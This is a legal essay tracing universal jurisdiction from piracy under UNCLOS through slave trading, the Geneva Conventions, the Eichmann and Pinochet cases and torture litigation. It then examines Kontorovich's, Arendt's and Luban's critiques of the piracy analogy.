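A state can seize pirates only on the high seas or in another place outside every state's jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* describes this power, which Article 105 of the convention grants, as universal jurisdiction. Universal jurisdiction over other crimes usually lets a state try a suspect who turns up on its territory, but with pirates the state can also go out and make the arrest, because they are not in another state's territory. If the pirates flee into another country's territorial sea, the pursuers need that country's permission to follow.

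Under Article 105, the courts of the state that made the seizure may decide the penalties. The article does not expressly let another state hold the trial, and in 2010 a court in Rotterdam had to decide whether that was allowed. The Danish navy had captured five Somalis after an attack on a cargo ship from the Dutch Antilles and had handed them to the Netherlands. The court held that Article 105 does not give the seizing state the sole right to try suspects. The Netherlands was linked to the case through the ship's flag, but the court's reasoning also supports transfers to countries without such a link.

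A court still needs a national law to apply. The Harvard commentary described piracy as only a special ground of jurisdiction, which each state may use as much or as little as it likes, and not strictly a crime under the law of nations. Story and Moore had called it an offence against the law of nations, but the difference often matters little in court. Story's court could convict only because Congress had passed a statute. Britain's *Merchant Shipping and Maritime Security Act 1997* (1997) reproduces Article 101 in a schedule and treats it as part of the law of nations. Some states have no offence of piracy, and others require a link to the state, such as the ship's flag or the victim's nationality.

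States do not have to try the pirates they catch. Article 100 obliges them to cooperate "to the fullest possible extent" in repressing piracy, but Article 105 permits them to seize and punish pirates without requiring it. In 1958 governments rejected a proposal to make prosecution a duty. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal in a case between Italy and India held that the duty to cooperate does not necessarily require a state to capture or prosecute anyone. Scovazzi and Treves find it illogical that a state may arrest suspects and then let them go, and they proposed requiring it to prosecute them or transfer them to a state that will. They cite ten suspects whom the Russian navy caught in 2010 and reportedly set adrift in an inflatable boat, 300 nautical miles from land and without navigational equipment. The navy presumed they had died.

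### Helpers on land

Piracy depends on people who never attack a ship, and two clauses of Article 101 cover them. One makes it piracy to take part voluntarily in operating a ship while knowing the facts that make it a pirate ship. This includes the engineer and perhaps the cook. The other covers inciting or intentionally facilitating piracy. Scovazzi and Treves give the examples of a person who sells the pirates weapons or ladders, a banker who lends them money and a negotiator who bargains for the ransom. The law treats these people as pirates, not just as accomplices. But a shopkeeper who sells a ladder without knowing its purpose is not covered, because the facilitation must be intentional.

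Article 101's clauses on helping pirates do not specify where the help has to take place. The words "on the high seas" appear only in the part about violence. The Harvard commentary had taken the narrow view that if someone helped pirates from within a country's territory, that country could deal with him but other states could not try him.

American courts had to decide the point in the case of Ali Mohamed Ali. In November 2008 Ali boarded a Danish ship that pirates had hijacked and were holding off Somalia, and he acted as their interpreter and negotiator. The owners paid $1.7 million, and Ali received $100,000 of it, according to Scovazzi and Treves. In 2010 he became director general of the education ministry in Somaliland, a self-declared state in northern Somalia. The following year he accepted an invitation to an education conference in North Carolina. The invitation was a ruse, and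 American officers arrested him when he landed near Washington.

Prosecutors charged Ali with aiding and abetting both piracy and hostage-taking, and with conspiring to commit both. In July 2012 the trial judge dismissed the charge of conspiracy to commit piracy. She allowed the charge of aiding piracy to go ahead only for what he had done while on the high seas, which was very little, because the ship had spent most of the time in Somali waters. In *Response*, a commentary from that month, Kontorovich welcomed both limits. He reasoned that universal jurisdiction is exceptional, so courts should use it only for the precise conduct that international law clearly allows every state to prosecute.

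In June 2013, the appeals court disagreed with the judge about aiding piracy. It held that the piracy itself must happen on the high seas but that the person who helps may be anywhere, because Article 101 doesn't mention the high seas in its clause on helping. The court also rejected an argument based on Article 86, which opens the United Nations' *Part VII High Seas* and applies that part of the convention to the sea outside national waters. It read Article 86 as a definition of the high seas, not as a limit on where a helper must be. This is the better reading, since a rule about bankers and arms dealers would hardly ever apply if they had to be at sea.

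The appeals court agreed with the trial judge on conspiracy. Conspiracy law punishes the agreement to commit a crime, so it can apply to someone who agreed to a plan but gave no help. Article 101 does not include conspiracy, so the court refused to read the American conspiracy statute as covering foreigners whose only link to the United States was universal jurisdiction over piracy.

The hostage-taking charges rested instead on a 1979 treaty that requires its members to extradite or prosecute hostage-takers, and on the statute Congress had passed to carry it out. The trial judge had dismissed these charges as unfair to a defendant with no connection to the United States. The appeals court restored them, including the conspiracy charge, because the treaty gave the world notice that hostage-takers could face trial wherever they were found.

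At the trial in November 2013, the defence presented Ali as a go-between who had tried to get the crew released. The jury acquitted him of piracy but could not agree on hostage-taking, and prosecutors dropped the rest of the case early in 2014. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which part of the charge failed. But the case was always going to be hard to prove, because a negotiator for the pirates and one for the hostages carry the same messages and may agree on the same ransom. The prosecution therefore has to show what the negotiator intended.

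Prosecutors had less difficulty with another Somali ransom negotiator, Mohammad Shibin. In April 2012 a jury in Norfolk convicted him over the hijackings of an American yacht and a German-owned tanker, and he received life imprisonment. The tanker had no American link, so that part of the case rested on universal jurisdiction. Although Shibin had never been on the high seas, a second appeals court upheld his conviction in July 2013, also holding that a person can facilitate piracy from land or from territorial waters.

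Neither ruling allows police to enter another country to arrest a helper. The seizure power in Article 105 applies at sea, and a banker who lends to pirates is unlikely to be on board with them.

### How often states use the power

Kontorovich and Art (2010), in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy*, tried to measure how often states use universal jurisdiction to prosecute pirates. Earlier studies of universal jurisdiction had counted trials, but it is hard to judge deterrence from trials without knowing the number of crimes. Kontorovich and Art compared the two for 1998 to 2009. They took their data on attacks from industry groups and the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. They tried to leave out attacks in ports and territorial waters, which are not piracy, using details such as whether the ship was at anchor. They then looked for prosecutions by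 states with no ordinary link to the attack, excluding those by the victim ship's flag state.

Kontorovich and Art found prosecutions under universal jurisdiction in just under 1.5% of reported piracy cases. The true share of attacks was probably lower, since the International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, estimated that more than half of attacks go unreported. The figure does not measure how willing states are to try the pirates they catch, because it also includes the many attacks after which nobody caught anyone. Other evidence does suggest unwillingness. According to a press report that Kontorovich and Art cite, the Royal Navy captured 66 suspected pirates in 2009 and freed them all. A German prosecutor listed the cases that interested his country as those involving German victims, a German flag, a German shipping company or an arrest by the German navy.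 Trials far from the scene are expensive, witnesses are hard to bring, and governments worry that suspects will claim asylum.

Prosecutions increased sharply as Somali piracy grew, so the study's last years are not typical of what followed. In *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, Garrod (2019) asked whether the states holding piracy trials really had no link to the crimes. He examined the ten years from 2006 and the laws of 85 states. He found 1,248 suspects on trial in 23 states, which he calls the largest recorded number of piracy trials in history.

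Thirteen states that had sent warships to the region tried 22% of the suspects, in cases where the attack had harmed their own ships, citizens or companies. Ten states in the region tried the other 78%. Of these regional trials, 43% took place in Somalia, which does not need universal jurisdiction to try its own citizens. In the other 57%, the state holding the trial either had a close connection to the case or was acting for a state that had captured the suspects, under an agreement that brought it money and other benefits. Cases in which the state holding the trial had no ordinary link to the crime or the suspects therefore make up at most about 44% of the total, and probably less.

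Garrod concludes that universal jurisdiction in the usual sense does not exist in customary law, even for piracy. He thinks states have a narrower power, which he calls "no proof of a nexus jurisdiction". In his view, a state prosecutes when it or a partner has an interest at stake, and simply does not have to prove that connection in court.

His figures are strong evidence that governments rarely spend money on trying pirates for the good of mankind. They are weaker evidence about the law, because a rule that lets a court convict without proof of any link between the crime and the prosecuting state has the same effect on the defendant as universal jurisdiction. Kenya's courts addressed the legal question directly. In 2010 a judge stopped the trial of a group of Somalis whom the German navy had captured in the Gulf of Aden, ruling that Kenya had no jurisdiction over events so far from its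 shores. The Court of Appeal overturned his ruling in 2012. Kenya had taken the suspects under an agreement with the European Union, as Garrod describes, but the appeal judges based Kenya's right to try them on universal jurisdiction over piracy.

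## How the rule spread to slave trading, war crimes and torture

Until the twentieth century, piracy was the only crime that governments generally agreed any state could try. The rule has spread to other crimes in two ways. Sometimes judges have compared an offender to a pirate and concluded that any state could try him too, which leads to a rule of customary law with uncertain limits. At other times governments have agreed a treaty that defines the crime, takes effect on a known date, and obliges each of them to try or extradite suspects found on its territory.

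### Slave ships

Britain and the United States both passed laws against the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then tried to stop other countries' ships from carrying it on. While Britain was at war with France, its navy could search foreign ships under the laws of war, but that right ended with the peace of 1815. In 1817 the Admiralty judge Sir William Scott ruled that a British vessel had acted unlawfully in seizing the *Louis*, a French slave ship, off West Africa. He held that in peacetime a warship could stop a foreign ship on the high seas only for piracy, and that slave trading was not piracy. The US Supreme Court took the same view of slave trading in the *Antelope* in 1825.

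Britain could get around this obstacle if all nations agreed to treat slave traders as pirates, because the Royal Navy could then board their ships under any flag. *Hostes humani generis* traces Britain's attempts at such an agreement back to the Congress of Verona in 1822.

The US Congress had already declared slave trading to be piracy, punishable by death, in a law of May 1820. But the law covered only American citizens and people serving on ships that Americans owned or ran, so American courts did not need universal jurisdiction to apply it. It also did not oblige any other country to treat slave traders as pirates. The only man executed under it was Nathaniel Gordon, a captain from Maine. The American navy caught him near the mouth of the Congo in 1860 with nearly 900 captives aboard his ship, and he was hanged in New York in 1862.

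Britain had to get other governments' consent to search their ships for slaves, one treaty at a time. Portugal and Spain agreed in 1817, Spain in return for £400,000. Courts with judges from Britain and the other country decided whether to confiscate a captured ship and free the people on it, but they could not punish the crew. By 1882, more than fifty bilateral agreements allowed searches for slaves at sea.

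In 1841 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty that declared the slave trade equal to piracy, although France never ratified it. Governments had accepted this comparison as a reason to let foreign warships board slave ships, but even the treaty left the crew's trial to the courts of the ship's own country rather than the captor's.

Britain twice proposed treating slave trading at sea as piracy during the negotiations for the 1926 Slavery Convention. The other delegations refused, even though Britain would have settled for a right to board and search. Britain failed again in 1956. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now allows a warship to board a foreign ship suspected of carrying slaves, but it does not provide for any state to seize the ship and try its crew, as it does for piracy. Slave trading is therefore a much weaker precedent for universal jurisdiction than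 piracy, although the two are usually cited together.

### War crimes and the Geneva Conventions

Governments once tried to write the comparison with piracy into a treaty. German submarines had sunk many merchant ships in the First World War, and in 1922 the main naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that restricted such attacks. Anyone serving a state who broke its rules could be tried in any country where he was found and punished "as if for an act of piracy". France did not ratify this treaty either, so it never came into force.

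The judges at Nuremberg, who tried the leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, never used the phrase *hostis humani generis*. They based their authority chiefly on Germany's unconditional surrender, which had given the Allies the power to make law there. They also said that the four Allied powers had "done together what any one of them might have done singly". *Universal Jurisdiction for International Crimes* (Bassiouni, 2001) treats this as ordinary territorial jurisdiction, since the Allies were governing the territory. The judges added that any nation has the right to set up special courts of this kind, which sounds broader, but they did not say whether such a court would need a link to the crime.

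Some lesser-known trials after the war come closer to universal jurisdiction. A British military court in Germany convicted men who had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the concentration camps, though nobody alleged that any of the dead were British subjects. Another British court, in Singapore, sentenced a Japanese soldier to death for killing American prisoners in Saigon, which was then French territory. In both cases, however, the victims came from countries allied with Britain.

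The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 turned this practice into a duty without mentioning pirates. They protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Each convention lists the worst violations, called grave breaches, which include wilful killing, torture and biological experiments on protected people. Every party must pass laws to punish those who commit or order grave breaches. It must also search for suspects and bring them before its own courts "regardless of their nationality". It can instead hand a suspect to another party that is concerned in the case and has enough evidence to justify a trial.

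A neutral country therefore has the same duty as the countries that fought the war. Every state has joined the conventions, so the treaty rule on grave breaches binds them all. But the rule covers only wars between states, and governments rarely used it for decades. One of the first convictions came in 1994, when a Danish court sentenced Refik Sarić, a refugee from Bosnia, for attacking fellow prisoners in a Croat-run camp.

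### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Israeli agents abducted him from Argentina in May 1960, and Israel charged him under a 1950 law with crimes against the Jewish people, crimes against humanity and war crimes. His lawyer, Robert Servatius, argued that Israel could not try a foreigner for acts committed in Europe before Israel existed.

The courts answered that Israeli judges must apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law. On appeal, the Supreme Court added, citing the *Lotus* case, that Servatius had not shown that international law prohibited the trial. Either point would have been enough to reject his objection, but both courts also wanted to show that international law supported the prosecution, so they turned to the law on piracy.

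The District Court of Jerusalem's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, from December 1961, bases Israel's right to punish on a "dual foundation": the crimes were universal in character, and they were meant to exterminate the Jewish people. On the first point, the judges reasoned that, without an international criminal court, international law needed every country's courts to enforce its prohibitions. They cited the medieval Italian cities that tried wandering criminals and the maritime nations that had long tried pirates, and they quoted Blackstone and the Privy Council on piracy.

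The District Court found a more general principle in Grotius, who wrote that kings may punish extreme violations of the law of nature or of nations, even when neither they nor their subjects are the victims. However, Grotius was discussing a king's right to go to war to punish such violations, which is different from a court's right to hear a case.

The Supreme Court developed the comparison further in the *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962). It reasoned that any state may try a pirate because all states have a vital interest in protecting people who travel and trade by sea. The judges argued that the same reason applies "with all the greater force" to crimes that had shaken the international community to its foundations. In their view, a state that tries such a crime acts as an agent of that community, using its own courts because there was no international court.

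This reasoning depends on which explanation of the piracy rule is correct. The judges quoted the commentary to the Harvard draft on piracy, which gives two reasons for the rule: all states have an interest in the safety of trade at sea, and no state has territorial jurisdiction there. They relied on the first reason and passed over the second, although Eichmann's crimes had taken place on the territory of states. It is still disputed whether this difference from piracy defeats the comparison.

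The Supreme Court also acknowledged that lawyers disagreed. Judge Moore had written in the *Lotus* case that piracy was unique and that nations strongly resisted extending universal jurisdiction to other crimes. Other lawyers accepted it for more crimes, but only after the state holding the suspect had offered to hand him over to the country where the crime took place. The court essentially replied to Moore that practice had changed, and cited the British military trials after the war.

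The judges noted that Servatius had asked West Germany to request Eichmann's extradition and that it had refused. They also thought the requirement to offer extradition was only a matter of convenience, because witnesses and evidence are usually where the crime happened. In this case, most of the witnesses and documents were in Israel.

Servatius had a stronger argument in the Genocide Convention of 1948. Article 6 provides for trial by the courts of the country where the genocide took place or by an international court, and does not mention other states. The Supreme Court replied that the article created a duty for future cases and did not take away a power that already existed in customary law. That reading is possible, but the governments drafting the convention had considered and rejected universal jurisdiction over genocide, which the Israeli courts accepted by analogy thirteen years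 later.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 29 May 1962, and Israel hanged Eichmann within days. Argentina had complained about the abduction but settled that dispute with Israel in August 1960, and the court knew of no protest against the trial from any country where the crimes took place. This silence is some evidence that other governments accepted Israel's jurisdiction, but it isn't conclusive because they may have had political reasons not to defend Eichmann.

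The Eichmann case rested only partly on universal jurisdiction. Israel's Supreme Court also agreed with everything the District Court had said about the country's connection to the Jewish victims. It concentrated on universality partly because Eichmann had also helped deport Poles, Slovenes and Roma. Amnesty International's *Eichmann Supreme Court Judgment* (2012) calls the case the first universal jurisdiction case in over a decade, and counts earlier ones in the United States, Britain and other Commonwealth countries. But the Israeli judges explained the reasoning at much greater length than earlier courts had, and later courts borrowed it.

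### From hijackers to torturers

People often call aircraft hijackers "air pirates", but most seize the aircraft they are already on, so they do not meet the legal definition of piracy. After a wave of hijackings in the late 1960s, governments agreed a treaty in The Hague in 1970 to close this gap.

Suppose a passenger forces a French airliner to land in Algeria, escapes and later turns up in Sweden. The Hague Convention defines the offence and requires every party to punish it severely. It also requires the countries with the closest links to establish jurisdiction. In this case, those are France, where the aircraft is registered, and Algeria, where it landed with the hijacker on board.

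Under Article 4, every other party must give its courts jurisdiction for cases where the suspect is found on its territory and it does not extradite him to one of the linked countries. Sweden therefore needs a law that covers a hijacking with no Swedish connection. If Sweden finds a suspect on its territory, it must look into the facts, notify the countries concerned and, if the circumstances warrant it, detain him. Under Article 7, it must then extradite him or, "without exception whatsoever", submit the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors decide as they would in any other serious case, so they can drop it if the evidence is weak.

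Governments reused this combination of Articles 4 and 7 in treaties on aircraft sabotage, attacks on diplomats and hostage-taking.

In 1984 states used the rule again in the UN Convention against Torture. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, for purposes such as obtaining a confession, by a public official or with an official's consent. Because the crime involves officials, foreign trials are especially important. A government that tortures its opponents is unlikely to prosecute its own police, and it may pass an amnesty before it loses power.

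Article 4 of the UN Convention against Torture requires each party to make all torture a crime. Article 5 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory or by its nationals, and allows it to do so when the victim is a national, if it considers this appropriate. Each party must also establish jurisdiction over any suspect who is present on its territory and whom it does not extradite to a country with one of those links. Article 6 covers detention and inquiry, and Article 7 requires the party to extradite the suspect or submit the case for prosecution.

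During the negotiations, some governments wanted to let a state with no ordinary link to the crime act only after it had refused an extradition request. They dropped this demand in 1984, so a country that finds a foreign torturer on its territory does not have to wait for an extradition request before acting.

### Pinochet

General Augusto Pinochet led the 1973 coup in Chile and ruled the country until March 1990. In 1998 he travelled to London for medical treatment. Spain asked for his extradition, and police arrested him in hospital that October. The allegations included torture, murder and hostage-taking, mostly in Chile. Most of the charges had no connection with Spain, and none of the alleged victims or perpetrators was British.

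Britain's highest court at the time was a committee of judges in the House of Lords. A first panel decided by three votes to two that Pinochet was not immune, but the House set the decision aside because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. A new panel of seven ruled on 24 March 1999. The House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999) addresses which charges could lead to extradition and whether Pinochet had immunity from them as a former head of state.

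Extradition required double criminality, meaning that the conduct had to be a crime under both Spanish and British law. The House of Lords held that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place. A lower court had required only that it be a crime when Spain made its request. Torture committed abroad became a crime in Britain only on 29 September 1988, when the statute implementing the Torture Convention took effect.

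This removed most of the case, because most of the 32 charges prosecutors had drawn up concerned torture between 1973 and 1977. The remaining charges covered one act of torture on 24 June 1989, the parts of the alleged conspiracies to torture that fell after September 1988, and conspiracy in Spain to commit murder there.

The ruling on immunity narrowed the case again. Former heads of state normally keep their immunity for official acts, which protected Pinochet from the murder charges, but six of the seven judges held that it did not cover the remaining torture charges. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, said that only officials, or people acting with official approval, can commit torture as the convention defines it. If official acts were always immune, no other country could try a torturer unless his own government agreed. Chile, Spain and Britain had all accepted the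 convention by 8 December 1988, so he treated that as the date Pinochet lost his immunity for torture.

Lord Millett's comparison with piracy would have made the case much larger. He argued that large-scale torture by a state had "joined piracy, war crimes and crimes against peace" as a crime of universal jurisdiction well before 1984. In his view, English courts could already try it under customary law, without a statute, so the older charges should stand. No other judge adopted this position. Lord Browne-Wilkinson quoted an American case's description of such offenders as "common enemies of all mankind", but he still excluded the charges that came before the statute and the treaty.

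The choice between custom and treaty therefore decided whether most of the alleged victims' cases could continue. It would also matter for AI. If governments agreed a treaty on rogue AI, a court that followed the House of Lords could not extradite an operator for conduct abroad before the court's own country had made it a crime.

A London magistrate approved Pinochet's extradition in October 1999. The British government released him the following March because of his poor health, and he died in Chile in 2006 without standing trial. The case still showed that a former ruler could be arrested abroad under the convention.

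### The torturer and the pirate in American courts

The comparison between torturers and pirates is best known from an American lawsuit. In 1976 a Paraguayan police inspector, Américo Peña-Irala, allegedly tortured to death Joelito Filártiga, the seventeen-year-old son of a government critic. Joelito's sister Dolly later learned that Peña-Irala was living in New York. She and her father sued him there under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims for certain violations of international law.

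In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a federal appeals court allowed the claim. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that the torturer had become, "like the pirate and slave trader before him", an enemy of all mankind. The family eventually won about $10 million in damages, but Peña-Irala had returned to Paraguay and they never collected the money.

Kaufman limited his statement to "purposes of civil liability". The court decided that a family could sue for compensation, not that the United States could imprison Peña-Irala for torture in Paraguay. The judgment is good evidence that international law already prohibited torture by officials in 1980, four years before the convention, but it only indirectly supports a criminal trial.

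*Demjanjuk v. Petrovsky* (1985) was a criminal extradition case, not a trial. Israel had asked the United States to extradite John Demjanjuk, a retired car worker in Ohio, on suspicion that he was "Ivan the Terrible", a notoriously cruel guard at the Treblinka death camp. Demjanjuk argued that Israel had no jurisdiction over murders in occupied Poland. The American appeals court disagreed, relying on universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity. It described the perpetrators of universally condemned crimes as the enemies of all people and said that any nation holding them could punish them.

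Lord Browne-Wilkinson quoted this case in the Pinochet ruling. He also cited the Eichmann judgment, on which the American court had relied, so the three decisions are not entirely independent evidence of what states accept. They show judges adopting one another's reasoning, which can help form custom if governments go along with it.

An Israeli court convicted Demjanjuk in 1988 and sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court of Israel acquitted him in 1993, after evidence from Soviet archives suggested that "Ivan the Terrible" was another man. The American appeals court then withdrew its approval of the extradition because government lawyers had failed to disclose evidence that might have helped him. In 2011 a German court convicted him of helping to murder Jews at a different camp, Sobibor, but he died before his appeal was heard. An extradition hearing decides only whether there is enough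 evidence for a trial, so calling the suspect an enemy of mankind at that stage risks assuming his guilt.

### Which crimes are covered

The Princeton Principles of 2001 list seven crimes as subject to universal jurisdiction: piracy, slavery, war crimes, crimes against peace (now usually called aggression), crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. The Principles leave open whether other crimes might qualify.

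Lord Browne-Wilkinson, one of the most prominent participants in the project, dissented. He supported universal jurisdiction where the suspect's own country had consented to it in advance by treaty, as Chile had under the Torture Convention, but objected to national courts trying the citizens of countries that had never agreed. His position rejects most of the jurisdiction that courts have claimed by comparing other crimes to piracy.

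Bassiouni, who led the drafting of the Principles, wrote in the same year that universal jurisdiction was less well established than human rights organisations claimed, and that some of the national laws they cited did not really provide for it. He also warned that universal condemnation of an act does not alone give every state jurisdiction over it. This warning is important because there are so many possible crimes. *The Concept of Universal Crimes in International Law* (Einarsen 2012) lists 150 types in an attempt to define which acts international law punishes or might come to punish, and leaves jurisdiction to a later volume.

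Terrorism is the best-known disputed case. The League of Nations produced a convention against it in 1937, after the assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia, but it never came into force. There is still no universally accepted definition of terrorism. Some governments fear that a definition would criminalise armed resistance to foreign rule, and others worry about its effect on asylum. Instead, they have agreed treaties on particular acts, such as hijacking and hostage-taking. In 2003 an American appeals court held, in *United States v. Yousef*, that customary law does not give states universal jurisdiction over terrorism in general, partly because states cannot agree on what terrorism is.

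The table starts with the seven crimes in the Princeton Principles and adds the main treaty offences and terrorism.

| Crime | Source of jurisdiction | How far states agree |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Custom, confirmed in the law of the sea conventions | Almost complete agreement, though Garrod disputes that states act without a link |
| Slavery and slave trading | Custom, mainly by comparison with piracy; treaties allow boarding at sea | All condemn it, but support for trial by any state is much thinner |
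| War crimes | The 1949 Geneva Conventions for grave breaches; custom for other war crimes | All states have accepted the duty for grave breaches; there is less agreement about civil wars |
| Crimes against peace (aggression) | Claimed under custom | Little agreement; many think one state's courts should not judge another state's decision to go to war |
| Crimes against humanity | Custom, with *Eichmann* as a leading case; no general treaty in force | Wide but incomplete support |
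| Genocide | Custom; the 1948 convention does not provide for trial by any state | Wide support, despite the convention's narrower wording |
| Torture | The 1984 convention; also claimed under custom | More than 170 states have joined; the position of the others is less certain |
| Hijacking and hostage-taking | The 1970 and 1979 conventions | Most states have joined; jurisdiction over nationals of the others is open to dispute |
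| Terrorism in general | No general treaty in force, only treaties on particular acts | Disputed, with no agreed definition |

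## Whether the comparison with piracy justifies the wider rule

The judges who upheld Adolf Eichmann's conviction reasoned that if any state may try a pirate, any state may try a man who helped to murder millions. Supporters of universal jurisdiction still use this argument, partly because it makes the rule look centuries old. It also makes limiting the rule to piracy look perverse, since a man accused of genocide would then have a defence that a pirate lacks. And if governments accepted foreign trials of pirates because the crime was so terrible, they should accept them for worse crimes.

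In *The Piracy Analogy* (2004), Kontorovich argues that the comparison with piracy gets the history wrong. Every court could try pirates, he claims, but the reason was never the wickedness of piracy, so it cannot serve as a precedent for crimes that courts have chosen for their wickedness. He does not say that trying foreign torturers is a bad idea.

### Robbery with a licence

Kontorovich starts with privateers, who robbed merchant ships just as pirates did, but with a government's permission. A captured pirate could be hanged in any port, whereas a captured privateer eventually went home, so defendants in piracy trials often admitted the robbery and argued that they had a valid licence. The verdict could depend on whether the official who signed the licence had taken office by the date on it.

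Nobody could defend a genocide by showing a government licence, as sea robbers once could. Kontorovich argues that if people had felt about sea robbery as they now feel about genocide, a licence might have lessened the guilt but could not have removed it. Yet governments gave licences to almost anyone who asked. During the American War of Independence, the Continental Congress issued 1,697 of them and individual states issued hundreds more, and the licensed ships captured about 2,200 British vessels.

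Kontorovich finds that many people at the time thought a privateer's licence made only a slight moral difference. In a poem of 1618, John Harington greeted a privateer as "fellow Thiefe", and a Virginia judge asked in a note published in 1795 whether privateering was "any thing but piracy licensed imperialy". Kontorovich accepts that there would be a serious objection to his argument if people had thought the licence made a great moral difference, as a marriage certificate or a declaration of war did.

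He next argues that piracy was only a kind of robbery, which people have long considered less serious than murder or rape. Murder at sea without robbery was not piracy under the older law. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Furlong* (1820), Justice William Johnson wrote that every nation could try robbery at sea, but that no nation had a recognised right to try a murder aboard another country's ship. He thought nations had not needed to share jurisdiction over murder because it was so abhorrent that each could rely on the others to punish it. On this reasoning, the gravity of a crime counted against universal jurisdiction.

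Pirates did face the death penalty, but Kontorovich attributes this to how hard they were to catch. When a state can punish only a few offenders, it may punish them more harshly to deter the rest. He compares this to the hanging of horse thieves in the American West.

The label "enemy of all mankind" is also weak evidence that pirates were exceptionally wicked. The English judge Matthew Hale used it for murderers, whom foreign courts could not try. In an 1885 New York case about the *Ambrose Light*, a ship that Colombian rebels were using against their government, the ship's owners argued that people with only one enemy could not be enemies of mankind. The judge called the phrase "mere embellishment, and no part of the legal definition", though he released the ship on other grounds. Kontorovich adds that if pirates really attacked everyone, no state would need universal jurisdiction, because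 each could try them for the harm it suffered.

Vattel's claim that any state could punish poisoners and arsonists is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this account, because it shows that the idea that some crimes on land concern everyone predates Eichmann's trial. But Vattel was a jurist proposing a rule, and the *Furlong* judgment suggests that courts had not adopted it.

Kontorovich's criticism of the Israeli judges is less convincing. He says they explained the piracy rule by piracy's "injurious and murderous effect" without offering historical evidence. But the judges also relied on all states' interest in safe trade at sea, and he acknowledges in a footnote that they may have required a crime with an international character. Showing that piracy was not especially evil does not rebut the argument from shared interest.

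### What set piracy apart

Kontorovich (2004), in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction*, attributes the rule to six features of piracy. Pirates were private people who had given up the protection of any government, so their home states were unlikely to object to a foreign trial. They worked on the high seas, where policing is difficult. They did material damage to the ships, citizens and trade of many countries. All states treated piracy as a crime and imposed the same penalty, and the definition was too narrow for courts to stretch it for political purposes.

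The shared penalty mattered because a trial in one country prevented a second trial elsewhere. If one state hanged pirates and another fined them, a pirate would try to surrender to the lenient one, and the countries he had robbed would be angry about the light sentence.

Torture has few of these features. Its legal definition requires an official's involvement, and officials usually have a government's support. It typically happens in a police station or prison on the territory of the state responsible, and many victims are that state's citizens. Genocide does not legally require an official, but it too happens on land and usually depends on a state's help. Sentences for both crimes vary by country. Kontorovich concludes that the newer crimes lack "many or all" of the features that suited piracy to universal jurisdiction. "Many" is fair, but "all" is too strong because states universally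 condemn both crimes and treaties define them.

The six features explain why other states would tolerate a trial, but not why any state would want to hold one. Universal jurisdiction adds only the power to try crimes that didn't harm the prosecuting state. Such trials cost that state money, while other countries get most of the benefit. Kontorovich therefore expected states to use the power rarely. He cites the legal scholar Alfred Rubin, who listed fewer than five cases in three centuries of states using it against pirates.

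Kontorovich explains the rule as a way around a problem of evidence. A state that tried pirates usually had some connection to the attack, but might be unable to prove where the pirates came from or whose ship they had robbed. Universal jurisdiction let the court proceed without that proof. Garrod later reached a similar view from the Somali trials. Kontorovich (2019) describes a modern version of the problem in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*. Many shipping companies register their vessels abroad, so their home countries cannot claim jurisdiction based on the flag. Universal jurisdiction allowed those countries to prosecute attacks on ships their citizens owned.

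This is a plausible explanation of how states used the rule, but it does not show that any future use must have all six features. For centuries piracy was the only example, and we cannot tell from one example which features mattered. Kontorovich was more cautious in the earlier article, suggesting that the rule might be a historical accident that survived because states so rarely tested it.

Later practice also counts against treating the features of piracy as conditions for universal jurisdiction. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, governments agreed to try one another's soldiers for crimes on land, although soldiers are neither private people nor outside a state's protection. States can therefore create jurisdiction by treaty over crimes that do not resemble piracy.

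### Pirates, officials and tyrants

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt objected to the comparison in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her account of the trial. As de Wilde explains, she thought any state could try a pirate because he acted on the high seas, which belong to nobody, and had chosen to live outside every organised community. Eichmann had done neither. He was a dutiful civil servant whose crimes were possible only "under a criminal law and by a criminal state". Her objection therefore did not depend on how wicked people thought pirates were. She thought the court had used the comparison to avoid the hardest question in the case, which was how to judge a man for doing what his own state required.

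In *The Piracy Analogy*, Kontorovich says that objections of this kind have some merit but miss the point, because the courts relied on the gravity of the crime rather than on who committed it. Yet he lists the pirate's private status first among the six features. The two objections support each other, since Kontorovich shows that gravity does not connect Eichmann to the pirate, and Arendt shows that their relationship to the state does not either.

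Arendt rejected the comparison with piracy, but she still wrote that Eichmann was a new type of criminal who was "in actual fact" an enemy of mankind. Luban quotes the phrase with approval. One can therefore reject the comparison and still believe that some crimes concern everyone.

Luban answers the argument about privateers by saying that the missing licence was itself the offence. If piracy was an insult to state authority, as he believes, the same robbery could be respectable with a licence and a capital crime without one. Justice Story gave some support to this reading in 1844, when he explained that pirates are enemies of mankind because they attack the ships of any nation without "any pretence of public authority".

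This is a good reply to the claim that piracy was ordinary robbery, but it weakens the comparison with Eichmann. If the pirate's offence was to act without a state's authority, then an official who deports people on his government's orders is more like a privateer. The comparison would not cover even Pinochet's alleged crimes, which he could have committed only as a ruler.

In his reply to his critics, Luban calls the resemblance between the modern criminal and the ancient pirate misleading. He says the better comparison is with the ancient tyrant, who turned the power of the state against people. There are precedents for calling tyrants enemies of all mankind. John Locke, for example, wrote in 1689 that a ruler who systematically violates his subjects' rights is the "common Enemy and Pest of Mankind".

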